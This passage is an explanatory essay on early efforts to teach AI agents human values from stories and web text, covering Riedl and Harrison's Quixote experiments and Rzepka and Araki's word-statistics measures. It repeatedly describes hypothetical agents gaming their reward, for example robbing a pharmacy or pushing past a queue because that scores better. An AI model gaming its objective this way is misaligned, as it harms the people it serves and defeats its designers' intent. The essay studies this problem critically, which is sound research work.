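# Teaching machines human values through stories and text: proposals made before 2018 and what language models learned

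## What it means for a machine to get its values from text

Between about 2005 and 2017, before large language models existed, several groups of researchers proposed that machines could acquire human values by reading. Computer scientists who worked on narrative wanted to train software on stories. Others searched the web for people's moral opinions, and some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) treated the written record as evidence of what people want. An ordinary errand illustrates the difficulty they were all trying to avoid.

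In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology describe a robot sent to collect a prescription for a person too ill to leave home. It receives a large reward for getting the medicine and a small penalty for each action along the way. Robbing the pharmacy takes fewer actions than waiting in line, so the robot may well learn to rob it. Everwas' blog post *How to train a robot to be nice* (2016) reprints the passage.

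The robot in the example learns by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a higher total of numerical rewards. The usual set-up, which Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, also follow, has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and a rule for how likely each next state is after an action. A reward function gives each action or state its number. Training searches for a policy, meaning a choice of action for every state, that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

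r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

In an invented example, γ is 1, getting the medicine earns a reward of 100, and each action subtracts 1. Stealing the medicine in 8 actions totals 92, while getting it honestly, which involves a doctor, a bank, a queue and a till, might take 25 actions and total 75. Raising the reward for the medicine to 1,000 doesn't help, because both totals rise by 900. A penalty of 50 for stealing does help, because it lowers the total for theft to 42. But the best policy may then be to push to the front of the queue, which needs its own penalty, as does every other offence that the programmer didn't think of before it appeared in training.

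In Vice's *If We Don’t Want AI to Be Evil, We Should Teach It*, Riedl said that such a machine does harm without malice because it does not understand what harm is, and that listing everything it should not do is too hard and perhaps impossible. Short general rules do not solve the problem either. The National Academies' *Session 8*, a summary of a talk Riedl gave in 2017, records his complaint that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid harm without defining it, so nobody can tell whether psychological harm counts. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a more general form of this problem, in which designers who cannot capture exactly what they want reward something easier to measure instead. Later writers call the resulting behaviour "specification gaming" or "reward hacking".

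The value-loading problem, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is how to get a machine to pursue the goals its makers intend. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists several of his candidate methods. Programmers could write the values out by hand, breed artificial agents and keep the ones with good values, or reward good conduct. They could also copy the way children pick up values, or give the machine temporary goals and swap them for better ones once it has the concepts to represent them. All of these methods are hard to time, because an unintelligent machine may be unable to represent any value people would recognise, and a very intelligent one may resist having its goals changed.

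One exchange in the discussion under that guide splits the job into working out what we want, writing it down formally, and making it the machine's motivation. Value learning is an attempt to skip the writing down. It is value loading in which the machine infers the values from evidence, and nobody puts them into code. One way to do this uses Bayes' rule. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) describes a 2015 proposal of this type by Stuart Armstrong, in which the machine updates its beliefs about which utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) best matches ethical behaviour. In symbols, for a candidate U and evidence D:

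P(U | D) ∝ P(D | U) × P(U)

Suppose the machine starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses about what people value. Under the first, people care only about getting medicine fast. Under the second, they also care that customers pay. Suppose too that one account in ten would show a customer paying if the first hypothesis were true, and nine in ten if the second were. Each account of a customer paying then multiplies the odds in favor of the second hypothesis by nine, so three such accounts raise them to 729 to 1.

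P(D | U) depends on an unstated assumption about how people's values produce the texts they write. People seldom write down that they paid for something. *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (Riedl, 2016) illustrates this with a news report of a bank robbery, which includes what made that robbery different from others and omits what all bank robberies share. A machine that treated written text as a representative sample of life would wrongly conclude that people go to banks mainly to rob them.

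### Scripts

Researchers studying how readers understand stories had already named the knowledge that writers leave out. In their 1977 book *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding*, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson called it a script, meaning the usual sequence of events in a familiar situation. Their earlier *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975) described SAM, a program that used scripts to understand text. The standard example is the restaurant. Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand* gives that script four roles (customer, waitress, chef, cashier) and four scenes (entering, ordering, eating, leaving). Each action makes the next one possible. The script can branch, since a customer may order from a waiter or pick up a tray in a cafeteria, but the branches meet again at the parts that define the situation, which for restaurants are eating and paying.

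A reader who learns that John ordered lasagna, and later paid and left, knows that he ate it. *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) tested how widely people share such knowledge. The psychologists asked 33 Stanford students to list what people do in a restaurant, and only four of the 730 actions they mentioned came from just one student. When the psychologists had first asked for a "completely common, boring story" about a lecture or a visit to the doctor, students tended to write interesting stories about boring lectures. That habit is a problem for anyone who hopes to extract normal behaviour from stories.

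Schank distinguished scripts from plans, which people use when no script fits. His general plan for taking an object that someone else controls includes asking, giving a reason, bargaining, threatening, overpowering and stealing. Nearly all of these work only if the other party wants what is offered, fears the threat or cannot resist, but stealing requires only that the owner be away or distracted. Schank attached a question to the plan, "Am I honest?", which keeps stealing from being the default. The pharmacy robot resembles someone following this plan without that question, because it has no script for buying the medicine and its reward depends only on getting it.

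A script is not yet a set of values. Some of its steps are norms, the shared expectations about how to behave in a situation, but the script does not mark which ones. Diners usually look at the menu and pay, but nobody minds if they skip the menu, while skipping the payment is a crime. Separating the defining steps from the optional ones does not identify the norms either, because eating is as central to the restaurant script as paying, and a customer who pays and leaves the food has wronged no one.

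Both the story researchers and the web-mining researchers started from this work. Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues in Riedl's group objected that writing scripts by hand was a bottleneck, and set out to learn scripts from stories they paid many people online to write. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki of Hokkaido University, who mined the web, cited the restaurant script as an example of knowledge that people have to keep updating throughout their lives.

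### What text can supply and what a machine can gain

The proposals differ in what they use from a corpus, a collection of texts used as data. Text contains examples of characters and real people doing things, usually in some order and for some reason. Riedl treated the actions of characters as demonstrations of how to behave, and Quixote, the system he built with Harrison, turns stories about an errand into rewards. Text also contains opinions about conduct, such as praise, blame, verdicts and advice, and Rzepka and Araki (2005) proposed using these in *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics*. Finally, texts such as petitions, wills and letters of complaint are evidence of what people want, including wants that no one acts on or approves of. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Ernest Davis looked to the written record mainly for this evidence.

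What a machine gets out of its reading is a separate matter. It may come to predict what people do, or to predict what they approve of. Neither prediction amounts to a disposition to act accordingly. Take one sentence from an imaginary story:

*While the pharmacist answered the telephone, Daniel slipped his daughter's medicine into his coat and left, and for a month he was too ashamed to walk past the shop.*

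If the sentence is treated as an example of how to behave, it supports theft, at least when the pharmacist is on the telephone. If it is treated as a recorded opinion, it counts against theft, but only through the word "ashamed", and a program that searched for explicit moral judgments would find none. As evidence of what people want, it suggests that Daniel wanted his daughter to be well and also wanted to be someone who pays.

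A machine that has learned from many such sentences can predict that a desperate father will sometimes steal, and that he and his neighbours will think badly of it. These predictions don't determine whether the machine itself would pay or steal in a shop. It might pay because people disapprove of theft, or it might steal and, like a competent swindler, use the same knowledge to avoid getting caught.

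A machine can also have the disposition without the understanding. *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, a forum post about the Quixote work, quotes Riedl as saying that the system has not learned the lesson "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after training on its stories. That preference may be enough for an errand, but without a reason behind it, it gives little guidance in situations the stories never covered.

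### The proposals in order

- **2005.** Rzepka and Araki proposed a "safety valve" for machines, built on common sense gathered from the web, at a symposium on machine ethics.
- **2013.** DARPA (2013), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, described Riedl's Scheherazade, a system for generating interactive training simulations. Its purpose was not yet moral, but Quixote later took its model of normal events from it.
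- **2014 to early 2015.** Bostrom's book set out the value-loading problem. Davis replied that a machine could read the biographies of admirable dead people and do nothing they would seriously have disapproved of.
- **July 2015.** Rzepka and Araki (2015), in *Toward Artificial Ethical Learners That Could Also Teach You How to Be*, described an agent with a single rule, "always try to increase user's well-being but never violate common sense".
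- **February 2016.** Riedl and Harrison presented Quixote at a conference in Phoenix. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), the press release, called it a "primitive first step" toward general moral reasoning in AI.
- **October 2016.** Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, moved from the pharmacy to a simulated bank robbery.
- **August 2017.** Riedl gave the talk that appears in the National Academies' *Challenges in Machine Generation of Analytic Products from Multi-Source Data* (2017). Learning values from stories on the open internet would take deep learning, he argued, and researchers did not yet know how to do it.

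### Word vectors and language models

Some of these systems, and much of the work that followed, depend on turning words into numbers. A word vector is a list of numbers standing for a word, often a few hundred of them, computed from the words that appear near it in a corpus. "Pharmacist" and "chemist" both turn up near "prescription" and "pills", so their lists come out alike. The usual measure of likeness between vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

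cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Quixote uses it to match sentences in a story with actions open to the agent. Words that appear in similar contexts score high even when their meanings are opposed, as with "honest" and "dishonest".

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The first stage of training, pretraining, uses a very large corpus to adjust the network's internal numbers so that the words that actually came next get higher probabilities. In Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), Riedl described a long-term hope of feeding a whole culture's stories into a computer and having it "reverse engineer the values out". Pretraining feeds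 the network stories along with a great deal of other text, but trains it only to predict the next word.

The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the sentence about Daniel, it might go on with his confession, the pharmacist's call to the police or a magistrate's remarks. The model's character is the speaker or agent whose words and conduct it is producing at a given moment, and a base model can switch characters within a page. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant that behaves in a certain way. Developers show it sample answers and then typically use reinforcement learning, with rewards based partly on people's ratings of its replies. After this training, the model usually produces one character. Reinforcement learning also brings back the reward function, which may not reward what the developers intended.

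## Stories as examples of how to behave

In 2016, Riedl and Harrison of Georgia Tech hypothesised that if an AI could understand the stories it read, it could pick up the unspoken values of the culture they came from, and they reported some preliminary experiments. For example, a novelist who grew up among people who wait their turn at a till writes characters who do the same, but she seldom explains the custom. Stories also contain social protocols, examples of proper and improper behaviour, and ways of coping with adversity, according to a passage from the researchers' paper reprinted in R&D World's *Reading Robots May Learn Society's Ways*.

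The larger aim was what Riedl called machine enculturation, which means giving computers social norms, customs, values and etiquette so that they can relate to people more easily and will not harm them, physically or psychologically, or disrupt social life. He argued that a society's collected fiction could serve machines as the user manual that the society lacks, because its characters act out the society's values in situations that range from eating at a restaurant to saving the world. The stories need not be true. R&D World notes that the tale of the young George Washington admitting he cut down his father's cherry tree is probably an invention but still teaches honesty.

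Fiction is also full of crime. When Ira Flatow, the presenter of Science Friday, objected that a machine trained on television would learn that everything was about shooting, Riedl replied that learning systems pick out whatever recurs most often, and that antiheroes are a small minority in everything a society has produced. Frequency alone is a poor guide, though, since murder is common in detective stories but isn't presented as an example to follow. Riedl's better reply was that villains tend to get what they deserve, so a machine should in theory be able to learn that certain behaviour ends badly. To do that, it would have to tell heroes from villains and bad endings from good ones, and the system that he and Harrison built could do neither.

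### From stories to a plot graph

The method uses two programs, Scheherazade and Quixote. Scheherazade, the older one, learns what normally happens in an everyday situation, such as a restaurant meal or a date at the cinema, from many short accounts of it. Riedl wrote in a HuffPost essay that it could then compose plausible accounts of its own. Quixote converts the resulting model of events into a reward signal, according to Georgia Tech. Riedl named it after Cervantes's Don Quixote, who reads tales of medieval knights, adopts their values and sets out to live by them. The software turned out to have a weakness similar to Don Quixote's mistaking windmills for giants.

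Scheherazade builds its model from stories by paid contributors, so nobody has to write its scripts by hand. Li and colleagues collected 60 stories about bank robberies by asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, to describe how they thought a robbery would happen. Harrison and Riedl, who reused the stories, report that workers had to write simple sentences with a single verb, avoid pronouns, and use two given characters, John the robber and Sally the bank teller. In their sample story, John shows Sally his gun, demands the money, gets it and leaves. Sally then calls the police, and John is convicted.

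These rules make the stories much easier for the software to read. It doesn't have to work out whom a pronoun refers to, or handle flashbacks or figures of speech. But contributors still describe the same thing in different words, skip steps, make mistakes and put events in different orders.

Scheherazade handles the different wordings by grouping sentences with similar meanings into clusters, each of which counts as one event. "John showed Sally his gun" and "John pointed a gun at Sally" would probably land in the same cluster. The program discards any sentence that fits no cluster. This removes errors, but it would also remove an event that only one contributor included, such as John apologising to Sally on his way out.

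It then compares the events two at a time to see how they relate across the corpus. The result is a plot graph, a diagram of the events in a type of story:

G = (E, P, M)

E is the set of events. P contains the precedence relations, written x → y, which mean that x must happen before y, though other events may come between them. M contains the pairs of events that never occur in the same story. In a graph for the pharmacy errand, leaving the house comes before everything else, and buying strong drugs excludes buying weak ones. When two events exclude each other and both lead to a third, one of them is enough, so the prescription can come from either the clinic or the doctor's office. Some graphs also mark certain events as optional.

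A plot graph is a script in Schank and Abelson's sense, except that a program can build it from examples. Like other scripts, it describes how events usually go, which may differ from how people should behave. An arrow from "withdraw money" to "buy strong drugs" shows that one came before the other in the stories, but not whether buying without money is impossible, illegal or merely unusual.

### From the plot graph to a reward

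Quixote expands the graph into a trajectory tree containing every story the graph allows. Each path from the root to the end of a branch is one complete story. If a customer may visit the bank and the doctor in either order, the tree has a branch for each order, and "go to the pharmacy" appears as a separate node on each branch.

Harrison and Riedl needed this duplication because the type of reinforcement learning they used assumes that the current state of the world contains everything relevant to choosing the next action. This assumption fails for stories, because whether a visit to the pharmacy makes sense depends on what the customer did an hour ago. Quixote therefore adds the agent's position in the tree to the state. This also stops the agent from walking in and out of the bank to collect the same reward repeatedly, since entering the bank earns nothing more once the agent has moved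 on to the next node. However, training takes longer, because the size of the learning problem grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

The events are still in the contributors' words, while the actions open to the agent carry labels that a programmer wrote. To connect them, Quixote adds up the word vectors of all the words in a sentence and does the same for each action label. For an event E that consists of n sentences e, and an action label A, it calculates the average cosine similarity:

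sim(E, A) = (1/n) × Σ cos(e, A)

Suppose an event has three sentences whose similarities to the action label "John shows gun to Sally" are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for an average of 0.8. The action counts as a way of carrying out the event if the threshold is 0.75, but not if it is 0.85. If no action passes the threshold, Quixote deletes the event from every plot.

Adding word vectors discards word order. "Sally gave the money to John" and "John gave the money to Sally" contain the same words, so they have the same vector, although only the first describes a robbery.

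The reward function follows from the tree. An action that carries out the next event on a branch earns a base reward, and every other action earns −1. In the pharmacy experiment, Harrison and Riedl multiplied the base reward by the event's importance, the share of stories in which the event occurs. In the bank experiment, they multiplied it by the similarity between the event and the action. They knew of no general method for choosing the base reward and settled on values that gave acceptable results.

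Weighting by importance assumes that people mention what matters, but people also leave out what they take for granted. If 100 contributors described a shopping trip and only 60 said that the customer paid, paying would have an importance of 0.6 and would earn 6 points with a base reward of 10.

The last stage is Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each action it corrects the estimate:

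Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and was 0.5 in both experiments. Suppose the estimate for an action is 0, the action brings a reward of 10, and the best estimate in the new state is 20. With γ at 1, the estimate rises to 15. It rises to 22.5 if the same thing happens again, and approaches 30 with more repetitions. Early in training the agent mostly acts at random, to find out about things it would otherwise never try. Later it mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

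### Why the honest route wins

The pharmacy errand shows what this reward does, again with invented numbers. Buying the medicine takes 25 steps. Eight of them are plot events: leave the house, go to the doctor, get the prescription, go to the bank, withdraw the money, go to the pharmacy, buy the drugs and go home. Every event has importance 1, the base reward is 10, and γ is 1. The other 17 steps cost a point each, so the total is:

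8 × 10 − 17 = 63

Theft takes 8 steps. Only leaving the house is a plot event, because in this tree a trip to the pharmacy does not count until the customer has a prescription and money:

1 × 10 − 7 = 3

Under a reward of −1 per step with no story, buying would total −25 and theft −8, and the agent would steal.

The result depends on the size of the base reward and on distance. If the base reward were 1 instead of 10, buying would total −9 and theft −6, so the agent would steal despite the stories. With these step counts, buying totals more than theft only when the base reward is above about 1.43. At a base reward of 10, if the bank and the doctor were so far away that buying took 86 steps while theft still took 8, buying would total 2 and theft 3, so the agent would again steal.

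Nothing in this calculation refers to theft. The agent loses one point for stealing the drugs, the same as for a step to the left. It buys them because the honest route passes more places where it can collect points. Riedl's remark in *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* that Quixote has not learned "do not steal" therefore describes the mathematics accurately. Harrison and Riedl regarded some of this flexibility as an advantage, since it allows an agent to leave the plot graph in extreme situations. But the reward function does not distinguish an emergency that might justify theft from an inconvenience, so a long walk to the bank can lead the agent to steal just as a dying patient can.

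The stories also guide the agent only on the events they mention. Between plot events, the agent looks for the most efficient sequence of actions, which lets it fill in details that contributors could not know, such as the way to the shop. If "wait in line" is not an event in the graph, the agent treats pushing past the queue as just a quicker way to reach the counter. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* raises a related objection, that stories may not be detailed enough for sophisticated behaviour such as driving a car. For example, a story might say only "Anna drove to the clinic", which leaves out nearly everything that makes a driver safe.

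### Pharmacy World

Harrison and Riedl tried the method in Pharmacy World, a simulated grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring home drugs, preferably strong ones. Strong drugs require money and a prescription, while weak drugs require only money. The agent can also steal what it needs. An examination at the clinic or the doctor's office fails to produce a prescription one time in four, so even an agent that doesn't steal must sometimes change its plans.

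The researchers drew the plot graph for this experiment themselves instead of deriving it from contributors' stories, and they linked its events to the simulation by hand. The graph's 13 events generate 213 stories, and the trajectory tree has 827 nodes. The base reward was 10, and training took 200,000 episodes (complete attempts at the errand).

The trained agent went first to the clinic and then to the bank. If the clinic had given it a prescription, it bought the strong drugs and went home. If not, it tried the doctor's office on the way from the bank to the pharmacy. When both examinations failed, which should happen about once in 16 attempts, it bought the weak drugs. It did not steal in any of these cases, even the last, where stealing was the only way to get the strong drugs.

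The Pharmacy World experiment is a fair test of the second half of the method. It shows that a reward based on a description of normal conduct can steer an agent away from theft without any rule against theft, even when things go wrong. It tests very little of the hypothesis about stories, because the values came from a diagram of honest shopping that two people drew.

In the passage that R&D World reprints, Riedl and Harrison say they believe that an AI with a culture's values "will strive to avoid psychotic-appearing behavior except under the most extreme circumstances". Riedl goes further in his HuffPost essay, claiming that the group has already shown that AI trained on stories "cannot behave psychotically", with the same exception, and that machines that conform to social values would "neutralize or marginalize" those that do not. The group's experiment, an errand in a grid world, doesn't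 support either claim. Riedl also says that an AI that has learned a culture's values is no more guaranteed than a person to act morally at all times.

### Robbery World

Later in 2016 Harrison and Riedl ran an experiment using the 60 accounts of a bank robbery written by real contributors. Its setting, Robbery World, has three characters, John, Sally and the police, and 97 possible actions, including pulling out a gun, handing over money, pressing an alarm and shooting someone. A single learning program chooses every character's actions. The scenario ends when John leaves with the money, is arrested or dies.

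The researchers first trained it with ordinary rewards and no stories. When the reward was for ending the scenario, the police arrived immediately and arrested John before he had taken anything. When the reward was for John leaving with the money, he walked in, took the cash from the register and left without speaking to Sally. Both solutions were efficient but did not resemble the robberies in the stories.

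Scheherazade's cleaning step turned the 60 stories into about 350,000 plots, most of them the same events in a slightly different order. The researchers then matched events to actions, once by hand and three times with word vectors, using a different threshold each time. They set the base reward to 2 and trained for 500,000 episodes. They judged success by consistency, meaning that the best sequence of actions had to correspond to one of the plots used in training.

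With matching by hand, the agent acted out a robbery that passed this test. The automatic matching gave these results:

| Similarity threshold | Plots left | Nodes in the tree | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | A consistent robbery in which the police never appear |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Close to the behaviour with matching by hand |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | Consistent, but with odd actions |

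A strict threshold deletes more events, and plots that differed only in those events become identical, which is probably why so few plots remain at 0.8. The contributors had included the police in their story, but a setting in the language software deleted those events, so John gets away with his crime although nobody decided that he should.

At 0.6 the software had the opposite problem and found matches that did not exist. No action in Robbery World corresponds to "John sees Sally", but showing Sally the gun scored high enough to match, so the agent earned rewards for showing her the gun at many points in the plot. Harrison and Riedl concede that most people would find this unnatural. The agent still passed their test because, according to the matching, it had followed a plot in the corpus. A system like this can therefore be scored as fully agreeing with its stories while doing something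 that no contributor described.

The researchers wanted people who can't program to be able to create believable characters for games and training simulations, and a bank robber who talks to the teller is more believable than one who ignores her. As a test of value learning, though, the experiment shows that the method teaches whatever behavior the stories describe, whether that is shopping or threatening a teller the way robbers usually do.

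Georgia Tech's announcement described Quixote as learning that it is rewarded for acting like a story's protagonist and not its antagonist, but in Robbery World the protagonist is the criminal. Although the contributors' disapproval shows in the sample story, which ends with his conviction, Quixote treats an arrest as another event that moves the plot forward. It would therefore reward the arrest just as it would the threat with the gun. On Science Friday, Riedl imagined a machine that would recognize that villains come to a bad end. Such a machine would need a way to record that an ending is bad, but Quixote records only whether an event comes next in the story.

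### Stories that nobody wrote for a machine

The crowdsourced corpus was a substitute for the novels, films and fables of a whole culture. Riedl was open about how much it differed from them. He told Science Friday that the system was still getting very simple, literal stories, more like procedures, about catching an aeroplane or picking up groceries. He said that people telling even this kind of story to a computer tend to describe what should happen, and leave out theft because they would not choose it themselves.

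That helps to explain why the method works, but it also weakens the case for calling it reading. A contributor who writes down how to collect a prescription properly, in short sentences with one verb each, is close to programming the machine in English. Riedl saw this as an advantage, because almost anyone could instruct an agent this way. But instructing a machine through stories differs from recovering what a culture tacitly believes, and the 2016 experiments were evidence mainly for the first. According to the National Academies, Riedl used the term "curated corpus" for a body of data chosen because it all relates to one topic. Whoever chooses the data also decides in advance which situations the machine will be able to handle.

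The first difficulty Riedl describes with natural stories is that writers leave out ordinary details, as in his example of the bank robbery in the news. He concludes from this example that all stories interesting enough to tell are outliers from one another. A program that looks for what they have in common will therefore find little.

A story often describes an obstacle or a surprise in an otherwise typical situation, so a reader can, in principle, get round this problem by inferring that the opposite is normal. If a newspaper reports that a man left a restaurant without paying, the reader can infer that diners usually pay. But the reader has to recognise which part of the story is surprising. The same report might mention that the man had ordered soup, and it doesn't follow that diners usually avoid soup. To learn a script this way, a machine must already know much of it.

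Crowdsourcing avoids the problem by asking people directly for the typical case. Riedl suggested that many children's books and television programmes avoid it too, because they are meant to teach children what to expect at the doctor's or on the first day of school. He mentioned *Peppa Pig*, whose heroine does something new in each episode and usually faces a choice between right and wrong.

The other difficulties he describes concern understanding stories. Readers rely on common sense learned over a lifetime, and a machine might learn some of it, such as that things fall, more easily from pictures and video. Writers use metaphors, so a customer who "cleaned out" a pharmacy may have robbed it or just bought a lot. Causes and effects can be far apart in the text, as when a kindness in the first chapter is repaid in the last, and models of the time handled such long connections badly. Stories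 also jump back and forth in time, and their characters do things that a robot cannot.

Stories have one advantage over watching people, which is that they can report what a character thinks. Quixote couldn't use these reports because it deletes events that match none of the agent's actions. An errand robot, for example, has no action that matches a father's month of shame over stolen medicine. Quixote is therefore most likely to delete the part of a story that carries the moral judgement.

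Riedl concluded that because stories rarely state their values outright, computers would probably need to understand narrative as well as people do before they could extract those values. Enculturation therefore depended on an ability that did not exist in 2016. The experiments could not have confirmed the main hypothesis, which is about an AI that "can read and understand stories", because Quixote only counted, sorted and matched them.

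The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots?* reports two further limits that the researchers recognised: Quixote works best on jobs very similar to those in its stories, and human heroes sometimes do the right thing by breaking all the rules. For example, a hero who steals medicine for a sick child may be the most admirable character in the story. To learn from him without learning to steal in general, a machine would have to understand why the theft was right in that case, but a sequence of events with points attached doesn't include that reason.

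### Goofus, Gallant and later work

Harrison and Riedl, working with new colleagues, later changed both the stories and what the machine did with them. *Learning Norms from Stories (2019)* notes that paying people to write stories, as Quixote did, is still expensive. It instead uses an existing comic strip for American children, *Goofus and Gallant*, in which two boys face the same situations and Gallant behaves well while Goofus behaves badly.

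The strip avoids several of the difficulties because it describes ordinary conduct in plain language, and the reader can tell from each boy's name whether to approve. The researchers trained models to classify descriptions of behaviour as normative, meaning in keeping with social norms, or non-normative. Such a model sees examples of bad behaviour and learns that they are bad. Quixote never did this, and it treated stealing and walking the same when neither was the next event in the story.

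The classifier rates actions but does not take them. *Learning Norms from Stories* calls it a prior, meaning a general judgement about conduct that an agent can have before it learns any particular task. An invented example shows one way to use it. Suppose an agent trained only to fetch medicine would steal it with probability 0.7 and join the queue with probability 0.3, and the classifier gives theft a 0.1 chance of being acceptable and queueing a 0.9 chance. Multiplying the two numbers for each action gives 0.07 for theft and 0.27 for queueing. Scaled to add up to 1, these become about 0.21 and 0.79, so the agent now usually queues. The same classifier could be used for another errand without a new plot graph, if somebody can describe the agent's options in words.

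This makes the approach more general than Quixote but less informative. A plot graph contains a whole procedure, so an agent can learn from it that it needs a prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. A classifier only labels each action as acceptable or not. The label also depends on how the action is described, so a theft described as "took the medicine home" might pass, while "stole the medicine" would not.

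Classifying behavior as "non-normative" does not explain why it is. *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories (2022)* addresses this by training models to predict which moral principle a passage illustrates, from a fixed number of broad classes. The predicted principle is a coarse explanation. It could distinguish a lie from a theft if the classes did, but it would not show when a lie might be kind.

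In *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023), Riedl's group also returned to teaching an agent through a story about its task. Their system turns an example story into a knowledge graph rather than a plot graph. A knowledge graph is a network of facts, such as "the milk is in the bag" and "the cashier has the money". The system builds a second graph from what the agent observes, and rewards the agent for actions that make the two graphs more alike. The agent is rewarded for making its world resemble the one in the story, whereas Quixote rewarded it for going through the story's events in order. The experiments used text-based games, where the world is already described in words. Some of the games required common sense, and others gave the agent a particular character to play, so the method can still teach whatever role its story describes.

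By September 2024, Harrison was giving a talk on the same subject using different tools, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's T5, which are both language models. The slides, *Practical Value Alignment Using GPT-4o (and T5)* (Harrison, 2024), include the heading "Stories are Hard!" and still use an errand as the example, this time retrieving groceries from the store.

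## Moral judgements from word statistics

Between 2005 and 2017, Rzepka and Araki at Hokkaido University developed programs that search Japanese web pages for sentences about an act, such as stealing money, and check whether the accompanying words are mostly pleasant or mostly unpleasant. Unlike Quixote, which ignores a character's shame, these programs count words like "ashamed". They accept nearly any short description of an act, whereas a plot graph covers a single errand. Other researchers later used word vectors to get similar verdicts without searching for sentences.

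Before working on ethics, Rzepka and Araki tried to give a conversation program the average personality of Japanese internet users, a "Mr. Internet" who would wear jeans and like beer if most users did. This was much harder than they expected, so they applied the idea of average thinking to other problems, including the safety of household robots.

Their main argument is that most people behave ethically without learning ethics, just as they learn to speak without learning grammar. A robot could therefore learn to choose as most people in its culture do, without philosophers' generalisations. They suggested that machines "imitating millions not few" might be safer than machines that obey rules from a few experts. In *The First Challenge to Discover Morality Level In Text Utterances* (2009), Rzepka, Masui and Araki added that children start to behave ethically without having read Aristotle,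 Kant or Mill, and said they wanted to simulate common ethical behaviour "without analyzing why the majority react correctly". In the abstract of a 2013 talk, *Toward a Moral Judgement Algorithm Based on the Experiences of a Crowd*, Rzepka wrote that the rest of machine ethics tends to start from how things should be, while he started from how they are.

The analogy between learning grammar and learning morals is weak. A learner who copies most speakers of a language can't go far wrong, because common usage largely determines what is grammatical. Common behaviour doesn't determine what is right in the same way, since whole societies have accepted slavery. Children also have parents who correct them when they hit someone, while a program that only reads gets no such correction.

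### Liked, usual and expected

The 2005 design had one measure for telling good from bad, called Positiveness, and another for telling correct from wrong, called Usualness. Positiveness counts how often people on the web express liking, love, dislike or hatred for something. Rzepka and Araki printed the formula like this:

Positiveness = (C(disliked) + γ × C(hated)) / (C(liked) + γ × C(loved))

Each C is a number of search hits, and γ is 1.3, so that love and hatred count for a little more than liking and dislike. As printed, the value rises as people dislike a thing more. That can't be what they intended, because the same paper treats low Positiveness as a sign that something is wrong and the robot should act. Rzepka and Araki, in *Ideas for the Web-Based Affective Processing*, print the same fraction next to a scale on which 5 means very positive and 1 very negative. The positive words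 almost certainly belong on top:

Positiveness = (C(liked) + 1.3 × C(loved)) / (C(disliked) + 1.3 × C(hated))

Suppose a search for "cold beer" finds 135 pages with "liked", 50 with "loved", 12 with "disliked" and 10 with "hated". The corrected formula gives 200 / 25, or 8, and the printed one gives 0.125. The program then converts the result to one of the five levels. In the researchers' own searches, it rated beer as positive, cold beer as very positive and warm beer as negative.

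Positiveness measures what people like, and many things that people dislike are not wrong. A visit to the dentist would probably score badly. The measure also depends on who is writing. Rzepka and Araki found that most people who write web pages apparently like it when it rains, and conceded that this may not be true of most people. They thought this mismatch did no harm in a chat program, where an unusual opinion still makes sense. They also pointed out that sweets please most people but worry the mother of a small child, and planned to search for such exceptions.

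Usualness is how often a combination of words occurs. The program pays special attention to Japanese particles, short words that show what part a noun plays in the sentence. If a combination doesn't occur on the web, the program treats it as abnormal. A robot that misheard an order as "iron the goldfish" could find that nobody writes about doing this, and ask again. But usualness would rank common bad conduct, such as driving a little over the speed limit, above rare admirable conduct, such as giving a kidney to a stranger.

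Word statistics don't reliably measure what people do, because people write less about what they take for granted. Rzepka and Araki partly avoided this problem by using ordinary web pages instead of newspapers, which they thought contained too little about everyday events and people's natural reactions to them.

To let a robot act on these measures, Rzepka and Araki added one general assumption, inspired by the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, that people do everything in order to feel good. If a user says he is cold, the robot checks whether being cold is unpleasant, looks up what people usually do about it, compares that with what it can do itself, and offers to help. When the user is out, or only small children are at home, the robot has to decide alone and uses common sense from the web as a "safety valve".

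The program also looks for scripts, in Schank and Abelson's sense, and combines them with Positiveness. For example, "escaping" is neutral by itself but negative in a robbery script, where the other events include stealing and killing. Quixote had no such step. A robbery script may also contain a customer who escapes from the robber, so the program would have to keep track of who does what to avoid rating her escape as negative too.

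Rzepka and Araki expected that relying on web text would keep a robot's goals modest. By their count, the web had about 40.9 times more information on what to do after cutting a finger than on what to do when ruling the world. A program could use a threshold to ignore ideas that few people write about, but this would also remove good advice about rare emergencies, when a robot alone in the house would most need it.

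### Counting what happens after an act

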